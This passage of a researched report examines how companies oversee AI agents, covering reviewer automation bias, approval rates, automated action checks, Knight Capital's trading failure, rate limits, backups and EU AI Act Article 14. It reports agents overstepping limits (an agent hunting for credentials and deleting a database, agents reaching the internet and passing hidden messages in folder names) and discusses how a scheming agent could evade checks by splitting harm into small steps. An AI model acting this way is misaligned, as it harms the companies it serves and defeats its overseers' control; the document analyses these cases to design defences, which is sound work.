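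Each analyst saw only one malicious email with a false "safe" verdict, so the 46 per cent is about 26 of 56 people, compared with about 9 of 52 in the group without AI. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio between the two groups' rates could easily be two or four.

Analysts with AI help missed slightly more attacks overall, an average of 0.94 of the five malicious emails compared with 0.89 for those working alone. When the AI correctly called an email malicious, analysts with its help missed 12 per cent, against 18 per cent without it. On these figures, the AI reduces missed attacks only if it catches more than about 83 per cent of them itself, though the difference between 12 and 18 per cent may be due to chance. The AI also made analysts much less likely to call harmless emails malicious, which those working alone did 35 per cent of the time.

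A company overseeing AI agents adds human reviewers partly to catch attacks that its monitor misses, but in this trial people became much worse at catching those attacks. An attacker who can fool the monitor would also fool many of the reviewers.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated result too much and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. Many review screens create the same incentive, because a reviewer can approve an action with one click but needs ten minutes to investigate it.

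Hurrying may make reviewers' mistakes larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without an AI's estimate. In about 7 per cent of 560 assessments made with AI help, they replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it appeared to make their estimates less accurate. This finding rests on 38 cases, too few for a firm conclusion.

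Some analysts do overrule AI. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that researchers put into a working security centre. Analysts flatly disagreed with its verdict on seven tickets, and one caught a suspicious web address that the assistant had made up. But in all seven disagreements, the assistant's verdict was "malicious" and the analyst's was "benign". Bono's analysts were also willing to question "malicious" verdicts. The danger is a wrong "benign" verdict, and these seven tickets provide no evidence of whether analysts would question one.

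### People who approve an agent's actions

Many coding agents ask the user for permission by default before they run a command, so millions of people now do a small amount of oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post reported 93 per cent.

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. At some point in each session, the request on the screen showed a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the evaluation concerned permissions. They rejected the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous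 commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Approval therefore becomes more automatic with repetition, though most testers missed the danger even at the start. The testers had little to lose because the code was not their own, and people may take more care with a database their company depends on. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the comparison, since it was about to replace most of these approval requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

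The automated check blocked 137 of the 143 commands that people caught, and another 800 that people had approved. People blocked only 6 that the check had allowed, about 5 per cent of what it missed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. Adding a tired approver to a good automated check may therefore provide very little extra safety, although the reviewer's signature could make the improvement look much larger.

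People review some requests more carefully than others. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Anthropic's agent presented before starting work. Many of those rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans. Users also have no need to hurry at that stage, because the work hasn't begun. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, where such decisions should be rarer and more important.

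Many users avoid permission requests. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some time bypassed the permission system or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. In an earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development*, new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20 per cent of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the study, the figure was over 40 per cent for users with at least 750 sessions.

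Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. They may have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, like ONR's crane driver. That could be better supervision than constant approval. But the interruption rate doesn't show whether people interrupted in time. The agent's median turn lasted only 45 seconds, so a user who looked away to read a message could miss all of it.

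### How far training, staffing and AI can shorten the response

Some slow human responses clearly reflect poor organisation. OpenAI took 5 hours 34 minutes to begin stopping its agents on 19 July, more than ten times the longest allowance in the nuclear standard for a single action, so that delay is a poor guide to how quickly people can respond.

Adding reviewers mainly reduces the time alerts wait in the queue. In the earlier example, one reviewer receives 5 alerts an hour, and each takes an average of 60 minutes to clear, including the wait. If a second reviewer shares the queue, the average falls to about 12 minutes. A third would save less than two minutes more, because each alert still takes 10 minutes to review. Beyond that point, a company can shorten the response only by making reviews quicker.

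Training can do some of this, though the figures for nuclear operators already describe trained crews. Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, advises plants that rely on a human response to test that people succeed often enough and to repeat the training periodically. Practice at the specific task seems to matter more than seniority. In Bono's trial, the analysts with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails, probably because junior staff sort more of them in their normal work. Few reviewers could get that kind of practice on real agent sabotage, so most would have to practise on staged cases.

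Most of the evidence that AI summaries speed people up comes from Microsoft, which sells them. Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* reports trials in which security staff worked 22 per cent faster and 7 per cent more accurately with AI help. A study by the company of live operations, summarised by State of AI, compared 89 organisations that had adopted Microsoft's assistant with 88 similar ones that had not. After three months, the adopters resolved incidents about 30 per cent faster, but they may also have hired more staff or spent more on security.

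If a summary cut the review from 10 minutes to 7.8, the lone reviewer with 5 alerts an hour would clear them in 22 minutes on average instead of 60, so small savings matter a great deal to an overloaded team. But in Bono's trial, AI help reduced the time for the whole set of emails by only 11 per cent, which could easily be chance, and analysts spent 53 per cent longer on the malicious ones. Extra attention to dangerous cases is good for accuracy, but the alerts most in need of a quick response took longer.

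Bono also reports that analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with the AI. Of that gain, 83 per cent came from not showing analysts the emails that the AI had classified as safe.

Letting AI close alerts could shrink the queue far more than summarizing them would, but at the risk of discarding real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90 per cent of the false alarms in a simulated network, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. A better design can reduce this loss. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found that AI systems tended to dismiss attacks after a search of the records returned nothing. A redesigned system that searched more thoroughly before closing an alert missed 7 of 225 attacks, about 3 per cent. Neither test included an attacker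 who had months to learn which alerts the system dismisses.

Security staff seem to understand the risk of relying too much on AI. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners worried about this more than about AI making things up, and most wanted a person involved in decisions. Many were still willing to adopt AI because of competitive pressure.

These measures can work together. If an AI closes 90 per cent of the false alarms at the company that gets 1,000 a day, and two reviewers are always on duty and each takes 7.8 minutes per alert, the average response time falls to between eight and nine minutes. That would usually be fast enough to stop a theft that takes an hour. But an agent acting every two seconds could take about 250 more steps in that time, and the deletion at PocketOS would have finished eight minutes before the response.

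## Oversight designs and the delay each can tolerate

Even with an AI filtering their alerts, two reviewers may take eight or nine minutes to respond. A company can give them that time, or avoid the need for a response, by changing what its agents can do and when their actions take effect. The table compares six ways to do this.

| Design | Longest response that still prevents the harm | Main cost |
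|---|---|---|
| Pre-execution check | No limit, because the call waits for the verdict | The agent stands idle, and the check blocks some harmless calls |
| Mandatory wait before an irreversible action | The length of the wait | Legitimate actions also take effect late |
| Limit on rate or amount | The loss the company can accept, divided by the permitted rate | Large legitimate jobs take longer |
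| Default to pause | No limit for the reviewer once the agent has stopped | False alarms interrupt useful work |
| After-the-fact review with recovery | As long as a clean copy or a right of recall lasts | Storage, and disruption while staff restore things |
| Withholding the permission | No response needed | Somebody else has to do the task |

"No limit" means only that a slow response does not allow the harm to happen. The check or the reviewer can still make the wrong decision.

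### Stock markets and the check before the order

Stock-market regulators had to deal with fast, automated harm well before companies deployed AI agents. By 2010, some American brokers let customers' trading programs send orders to an exchange with no check on the way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) illustrated the danger in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million if nobody noticed for two minutes.

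Even if someone noticed after ten seconds, the program would already have placed $60 million of orders. The SEC therefore required brokers to run automatic checks before an order reaches the market and block any order that looks erroneous or would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital. With few exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer whose program is trading. Surveillance staff still get immediate reports of completed trades.

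Two years later, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, had the kind of failure the rule was meant to prevent. It had not fully applied the rule. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician installing new order-sending code missed one of eight servers. That server still held a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and on 1 August 2012 orders meant for the new code activated it. The old program no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

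Senior staff saw an unusually large position building up as soon as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate it would have passed the limit in roughly one second. The monitoring screen relied entirely on people watching it, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff made things worse when they attempted a repair by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on the old program there too.

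Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails naming the error, starting at about 8:01 that morning. The market opened at 9:30, so anyone who read and understood the first email would have had almost an hour and a half to act. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight checked orders before they reached the server where the fault arose, but not after. Its checks therefore failed Ferrando's first condition for a reliable check, that every effect must pass through it. The SEC said Knight lacked a simple control that compared the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Software could have detected that 212 orders had become thousands, even without identifying the cause. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

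Trading orders are easier to check than most tool calls, because each has a price and a size that software can compare with a limit. Software can check an AI agent's payments in a similar way. A shell command can do almost anything, so checking it usually requires another AI model.

### How well automated checks perform

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a second agent called auto-review can decide whether to allow the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Codex took 9,280 inside the sandbox, without review. Auto-review examined the other 720 and denied seven. After four denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.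 Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

Even if all seven denials were mistakes, auto-review blocked fewer than one harmless action in 1,000. To measure how much it misses, Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. Auto-review stopped 90.3 per cent of actions in which an overeager agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 99.3 per cent of attacks in which planted instructions told the agent to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. When they added deletion and tampering to the attacks, the share of attacks stopped fell to 90.2 per cent, though they consider most of the additional misses not serious enough to block.

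Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code works in two stages. First, an AI model acts as a fast filter, giving a yes or no answer and leaning towards blocking. The same model then reasons about whatever it flagged. Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the two stages together.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
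|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks but lets through two to three times as many dangerous actions. That may be a good trade for ordinary coding, where a person would soon switch off a check that blocked one call in 12. For the few calls that nobody can undo, a company could act on the fast filter alone and accept the extra false blocks. The 17 per cent miss rate rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent.

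In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work may not have agreed to permanently lose the work's history. Other mistakes look easier to catch, such as when an agent hits a login error and starts searching for other credentials. Anthropic's default rules block this behaviour, which the PocketOS agent showed shortly before the deletion.

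These tests may overstate how well the checks work, because the checks' developers ran them. In a later test described by Anthropic, the safety organisation Apollo Research inserted attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode against the attacks Apollo showed it, and Apollo tested it again with others it had withheld. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

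An outside stress test was much less favourable. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers wrote deliberately ambiguous requests and judged the 253 actions that followed. An older version of auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority and blocked about 20 per cent of the legitimate ones. Some of the missed actions never reached the checking model, because auto mode lets an agent edit files within its own project without a check. But the model still missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions it was supposed to check. Real requests are usually clearer, so these rates are better evidence of where the check is weak than of how often it fails in ordinary use.

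Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested both companies' products with 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions. None succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models, since only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded against Claude with no check. Auto-review made a larger difference than auto mode did, since the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol was 19.03 per cent without it.

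Real-time misuse classifiers have the narrower job of reading a conversation while the model replies and stopping the reply if it becomes dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer version, run on live traffic without the power to block anything, flagged 0.05 per cent of it, compared with 0.38 per cent for the previous version. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to get past it, testers found no single method that worked fully on all eight test questions. A first stage that needs little compute examines everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. This helped the system run on one-fortieth of the compute needed by a version that used one large classifier throughout.

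In preliminary experiments on the July attack, OpenAI also found that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI gives no exact rate, and blocked agents might have tried something else. Auto-review stops a run after repeated denials, which should help against agents as persistent as these.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not protect against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. The same caution applies to all these results, because most of the test cases involved overeager agents or outside attackers. How well a check did in those cases is limited evidence of how well it would do against an agent that has spent months learning what the check allows.

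### The delay that a check adds

Neither OpenAI's post on auto-review nor Anthropic's post on auto mode gives the added delay in seconds. The delay varies widely among research systems. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared checks for agents that control robots. With the fastest check, safe tasks took 0.91 times as long as they did with no check, probably because some ended early when the check blocked them. With the slowest, they took 20.4 times as long. A company could hardly run the slowest check on every step, but it might accept the delay for a few actions a day.

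The usual measure also leaves out the time an agent spends finding another way to do the job after a false block. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes another such check, defines latency as the time from receiving a proposed action to returning a decision. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a set of learned rules for a coding agent increased the average number of tool calls per run from 21.8 to 22.7, or about 4 per cent. More seriously, in 55 runs the agent failed to complete legitimate work after a rule had stopped it.

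Checks also use computing power. SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI expects its expanded monitoring to use about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

### Waits, limits and pauses

A mandatory wait works if staff can notice a request, decide whether to cancel it, and do so before the wait ends. Railway's 48-hour wait for deletions would be long enough for a request made on a Tuesday. But if an agent requests a deletion at six on a Friday evening, the wait ends at six on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone has returned to work. A 72-hour wait would give staff all of Monday to respond. The company also has to notify someone who will recognise a mistaken request, because otherwise the wait only delays the deletion.

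Waiting does little harm when nobody needs the result soon, as with deleting old data, but it is a poor choice when the delay itself causes harm. For example, an agent that finds customers' records on a public website should be able to take them down at once.

With a limit on rate, the company chooses how much it can afford to lose during one response. In the earlier example, an agent copied a 360-gigabyte archive at 6 gigabytes a minute, and a person took 19 minutes from the start of the transfer to stop it. If the company can tolerate losing a tenth of the archive, it has to limit the transfer to

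36 gigabytes / 19 minutes ≈ 1.9 gigabytes a minute

A legitimate copy would then take a little over three hours instead of one. The limit does not protect small secrets. A password file may be a few kilobytes, and would pass within a second under any limit that allowed useful work. Limits on each agent also add up, so a company with 1,000 agents needs a limit on all of them together, as the market access rule requires for a broker's total exposure.

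Default to pause combines an automatic stop with human review afterwards. The harm is preventable if

detection + timer + stopping ≤ intervention window

where the timer is how long the agent may keep working while someone tries to clear the alert. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for its most severe alerts. A company could set the timer to zero and pause the agent immediately, but every false alarm would then interrupt its work.

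The queue model used earlier gives an idea of the price. If reviewers take an average of m minutes to clear an alert and the timer is t minutes, the average interruption for each false alarm is

m · e^(−t/m)

If review takes 20 minutes on average and the agent is paused as soon as an alert is raised, each false alarm interrupts it for an average of 20 minutes. Letting the agent work for up to 30 minutes before pausing it reduces the average interruption to about four and a half minutes, because reviewers clear most alerts within that time. However, a dangerous agent that acts every two seconds can then take 900 more steps. Saving 15 minutes per false alarm doesn't justify that risk if the agent can do irreversible damage, but it may if the agent only edits drafts.

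Claude Code applies a version of this rule in auto mode, which hands control back to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session. If no user is present, the software ends the process.

No timer, even one set to zero, prevents harm from a call that has already run, such as the PocketOS deletion.

### Whether anyone can undo the harm

A company with a good backup can undo a deletion, so the fourth premise of the argument against relying on human review alone, that nobody can undo the harm, doesn't hold in that case. Staff then have until the last clean copy expires to notice the loss. If the company keeps daily backups for 30 days, reviewers who take a week still have plenty of time, although the company may lose up to a day's new data and can't use the database until staff restore it. PocketOS recovered its data but still had a 30-hour outage.

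Gradual damage is harder to repair. If an agent alters a few records a day and nobody notices for 40 days, every backup from the past 30 days contains some of the alterations. Keeping older backups helps, but staff then have to separate the false changes from weeks of genuine ones.

An attacker may also target the backups first. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups in 2025 systematically attacked backup systems, the services that control user accounts, and the software that runs virtual machines. They also deleted backups from cloud storage. A company therefore can't assume it will be able to restore its data when it needs to. Kutscher recommends keeping backups outside the main system of company accounts and in immutable storage, where nobody can alter or delete them.

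Releasing software in stages can give similar protection. When Freund found the XZ backdoor, it had reached mostly test versions of Linux, which left time to remove it before most servers installed it. But a staged release reveals a fault only if the faulty code runs during the early stages. Knight also installed its code in stages, starting five days before the disaster, but the fault stayed hidden because the orders that switched on the old program did not arrive until 1 August.

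Information leaks are the hardest harm to recover from. If an agent sends a password to a stranger, the company can change the password, and a quick response may prevent any use of it. But the company can't change a customer's medical history or take back a design that a competitor has seen, so it has to prevent such disclosures. Anthropic takes this approach in auto mode, which has a category of hard denials that includes sending code or secrets externally. Auto mode's check should never approve these actions, even if the user asks, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

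### Withholding the permission

If an agent cannot delete a database, no reviewer has to stop it from doing so. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox that sets where the agent can write, whether it can reach the network and which files remain protected. The sandbox also reduces the number of actions that need review. In OpenAI's sample, it handled 93 per cent of actions, and auto-review judged the rest.

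Withholding a permission fails when the agent can get the same power some other way. OpenAI's July agents reached the internet through their package service, and the PocketOS agent found a token that nobody had meant to give it. At Knight, an old trading program that nobody had used for nine years was still on the servers and could still send orders. To withhold a permission, a company has to find and remove every route to it.

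After the July attack, OpenAI began isolating risky research work at two independent layers, so that a sandbox failure alone does not give access to the network. It also cut the number of outside addresses its research systems can reach. This will inconvenience some researchers, and if a company makes legitimate access too slow, its staff may create ways around the restriction.

### One agent with four permissions

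Suppose an agent handles a company's suppliers. In an eight-hour day it reads 2,000 files, sends 60 emails, makes 40 payments and deletes one old database. The company could choose an oversight design for each permission based on how quickly the action it allows runs and how long afterward someone can undo it.

The figures below are illustrative. An automated check takes three seconds and flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, the same rate as the fast filter in auto mode. A person then decides on each flagged action. Each decision takes 12 minutes including the wait, which is the average for the two reviewers in the earlier queue example.

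| Permission | Time to run | Can anyone undo it? | Design | Delay in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | 0.1 seconds | Nothing to undo until the contents leave the company | Withhold files of passwords and keys; review other reads afterwards | 12 minutes, for one request to open a withheld file |
| Send email | 1 second | No | Check every email before it goes | 3 minutes of checks, and 60 minutes for a person to decide on 5 emails |
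| Move money | 2 seconds | Usually, for 24 hours | Check every payment, limit the daily total, review the ledger twice a day | 2 minutes of checks, and 36 minutes for a person to decide on 3 payments |
| Delete a database | 0.2 seconds | Only from a separate backup | Withhold the permission; the agent files a request, which takes effect after 48 hours | 48 hours |

The delays total 49 hours and 53 minutes, including 48 hours for the deletion. This total greatly overstates how much the design slows the agent, which can do other work while the deletion waits. If the agent can also keep working while people decide about the flagged emails and payments, it is idle only during the automated checks, which take five minutes, or about 1 per cent of the day. If it has to stop for those decisions, it loses 1 hour and 53 minutes, nearly a quarter of the day.

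The time oversight takes depends heavily on what it checks. Checking all 2,000 file reads as well would add 100 minutes. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing every action, the day's work would take 350 hours to review. Under the design in the table, reviewers handle ten cases, including the deletion request, in about 100 minutes.

The payments need three protections because each covers a weakness in another. The check may miss a theft. Two ledger reviews a day find most thefts in time to recall the money, but the bank may be unable to recover it if the thief has already withdrawn it. In that case, a limit of, say, $60,000 a day caps the loss.

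Email is the weakest part because nobody can recall a message from a stranger's inbox, so a harmful message that gets past the check cannot be undone. The fast filter missed 6.6 per cent of overeager actions in Anthropic's test, so a company with valuable secrets might require a person to approve every attachment sent to a new outside address. It could apply that rule only after the agent has opened a sensitive file, which would leave most email unaffected.

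### Objections to checking and limiting agents

The four-permission example suggests that checks can add little delay if the company is selective, although developers often object that they slow useful work. Automated checks may even save time where they replace human approval. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes). People who adopt a new tool early may be more productive anyway, so the check accounts for at most part of the difference.

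False blocks are a stronger objection. In the benchmark of robot agents, the unguarded agent completed 61.87 per cent of safe tasks. Completion fell to 59.20 per cent with a check that wrongly intervened in 2.68 per cent of safe tasks, and to 45.15 per cent with one that wrongly intervened in 26.76 per cent. Most of the lost useful work came from false alarms. A false block does less harm if the agent can try another way, as it usually can in auto mode.

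The number of blocks, which companies sometimes cite as evidence that a check works, can mislead because it includes false blocks. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer at which about 10 per cent of sessions contained a denial, and treats this as evidence that the check is useful. At a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, the same share of 26-call sessions would contain a denial even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous.

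Developers can reduce false blocks by loosening a check or by improving it. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic set the classifiers to block more borderline requests than before, to be surer of catching harmful ones. It later retrained the biology classifier on better examples. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the new version interrupts many fewer harmless requests and still generally catches harmful ones.

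An agent might avoid both checks and limits by splitting harm into small permitted steps. Splitting does not always help it. If a check catches each dangerous step with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it catches at least one of k steps is

1 − (1 − r)^k

With r at 83 per cent, three equally recognisable steps would almost certainly get the agent caught. But if the agent divides the work into ten steps that each have a 5 per cent chance of detection, the chance of detecting at least one is 40 per cent. If every step is indistinguishable from ordinary work, that chance is zero. The formula also overstates the chance of detection, because a check that misjudges one step will probably misjudge similar ones.

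*StepGuard* (2026) analysed 268 dangerous actions that a check had missed and found that 17.5 per cent involved risk that built up over several steps. Anthropic's check handles the simplest cases by treating a chain of commands as one action and examining what a script will do when the agent runs it. Limits on total payments help, but an agent that steals $100 a day would stay far below the daily limit of $60,000 and take $36,500 in a year. To catch it, the company has to compare payments with genuine invoices, much as Knight should have compared the orders leaving its system with those coming in.

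Finally, nobody can classify an action in advance if nobody has thought of it. The OpenAI agents in July passed messages to one another in folder names, which a rule about messaging would probably not have mentioned. Srikumar argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints work only for failures that someone has predicted, and that the others require monitoring. OpenAI is equipping its research systems with decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. A decoy can reveal an intruder even if nobody predicted how it would get there.

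A company can also list the actions that may run unchecked and check everything else, so that unfamiliar actions are checked by default. The list has to describe what each action can do as well as name it. As of June 2026, about 43 per cent of Claude Code's command-line users had told it to run any program in a language such as Python without asking. This permission is broader than it looks, because a Python program can send email, move money or delete a database, so auto mode ignores such rules.

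### What the Partnership on AI and EU law require

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, proposes that companies match monitoring to risk based on three factors: how much is at stake, whether anyone can reverse the action, and what the agent's design allows it to do, such as remembering earlier sessions or choosing its own tools. When all three factors point to high risk, the agent needs the strongest automated monitoring, with checks before actions, during them and across several steps.

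This is close to the reasoning in the four-permission example. The second factor is particularly useful because a company can often change it. But the proposal's examples classify reversibility by type of action. They list payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and actions through another company's programming interface as conditionally reversible. The PocketOS deletion fits both groups. A company would do better to record how long each action stays reversible and who can reverse it, since a payment that a bank can recall for 24 hours needs a different design from one it can't recall.

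The proposal also acknowledges that monitoring can cost as much as running the agent. It asks regulators to clarify how automated detection fits with the human oversight that EU law requires, according to a summary of the full report by RWATimes (2026).

The current text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, overrule its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that halts it in a safe state.

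Article 14 sets no response time. If an agent does its damage in nine seconds, a person would press even an excellent stop button too late. A regulator might reasonably conclude that such oversight is not effective, and that a provider who relies on people must hold dangerous actions until a person has decided whether to allow them. The text supports this reading but does not state it. The requirement to stop in a safe state is more specific, and would count against a button that abandons a database migration halfway through.

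The article does require a pre-execution check by people in one case. If a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. This check suits decisions that can wait as long as the reviewers need.

The article covers only high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, education, credit and policing. A coding agent like the one at PocketOS would probably fall outside it. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the start of the article's duties. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products. The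 postponement is partly meant to give companies time to get technical standards, which could set how quickly a stop has to work.
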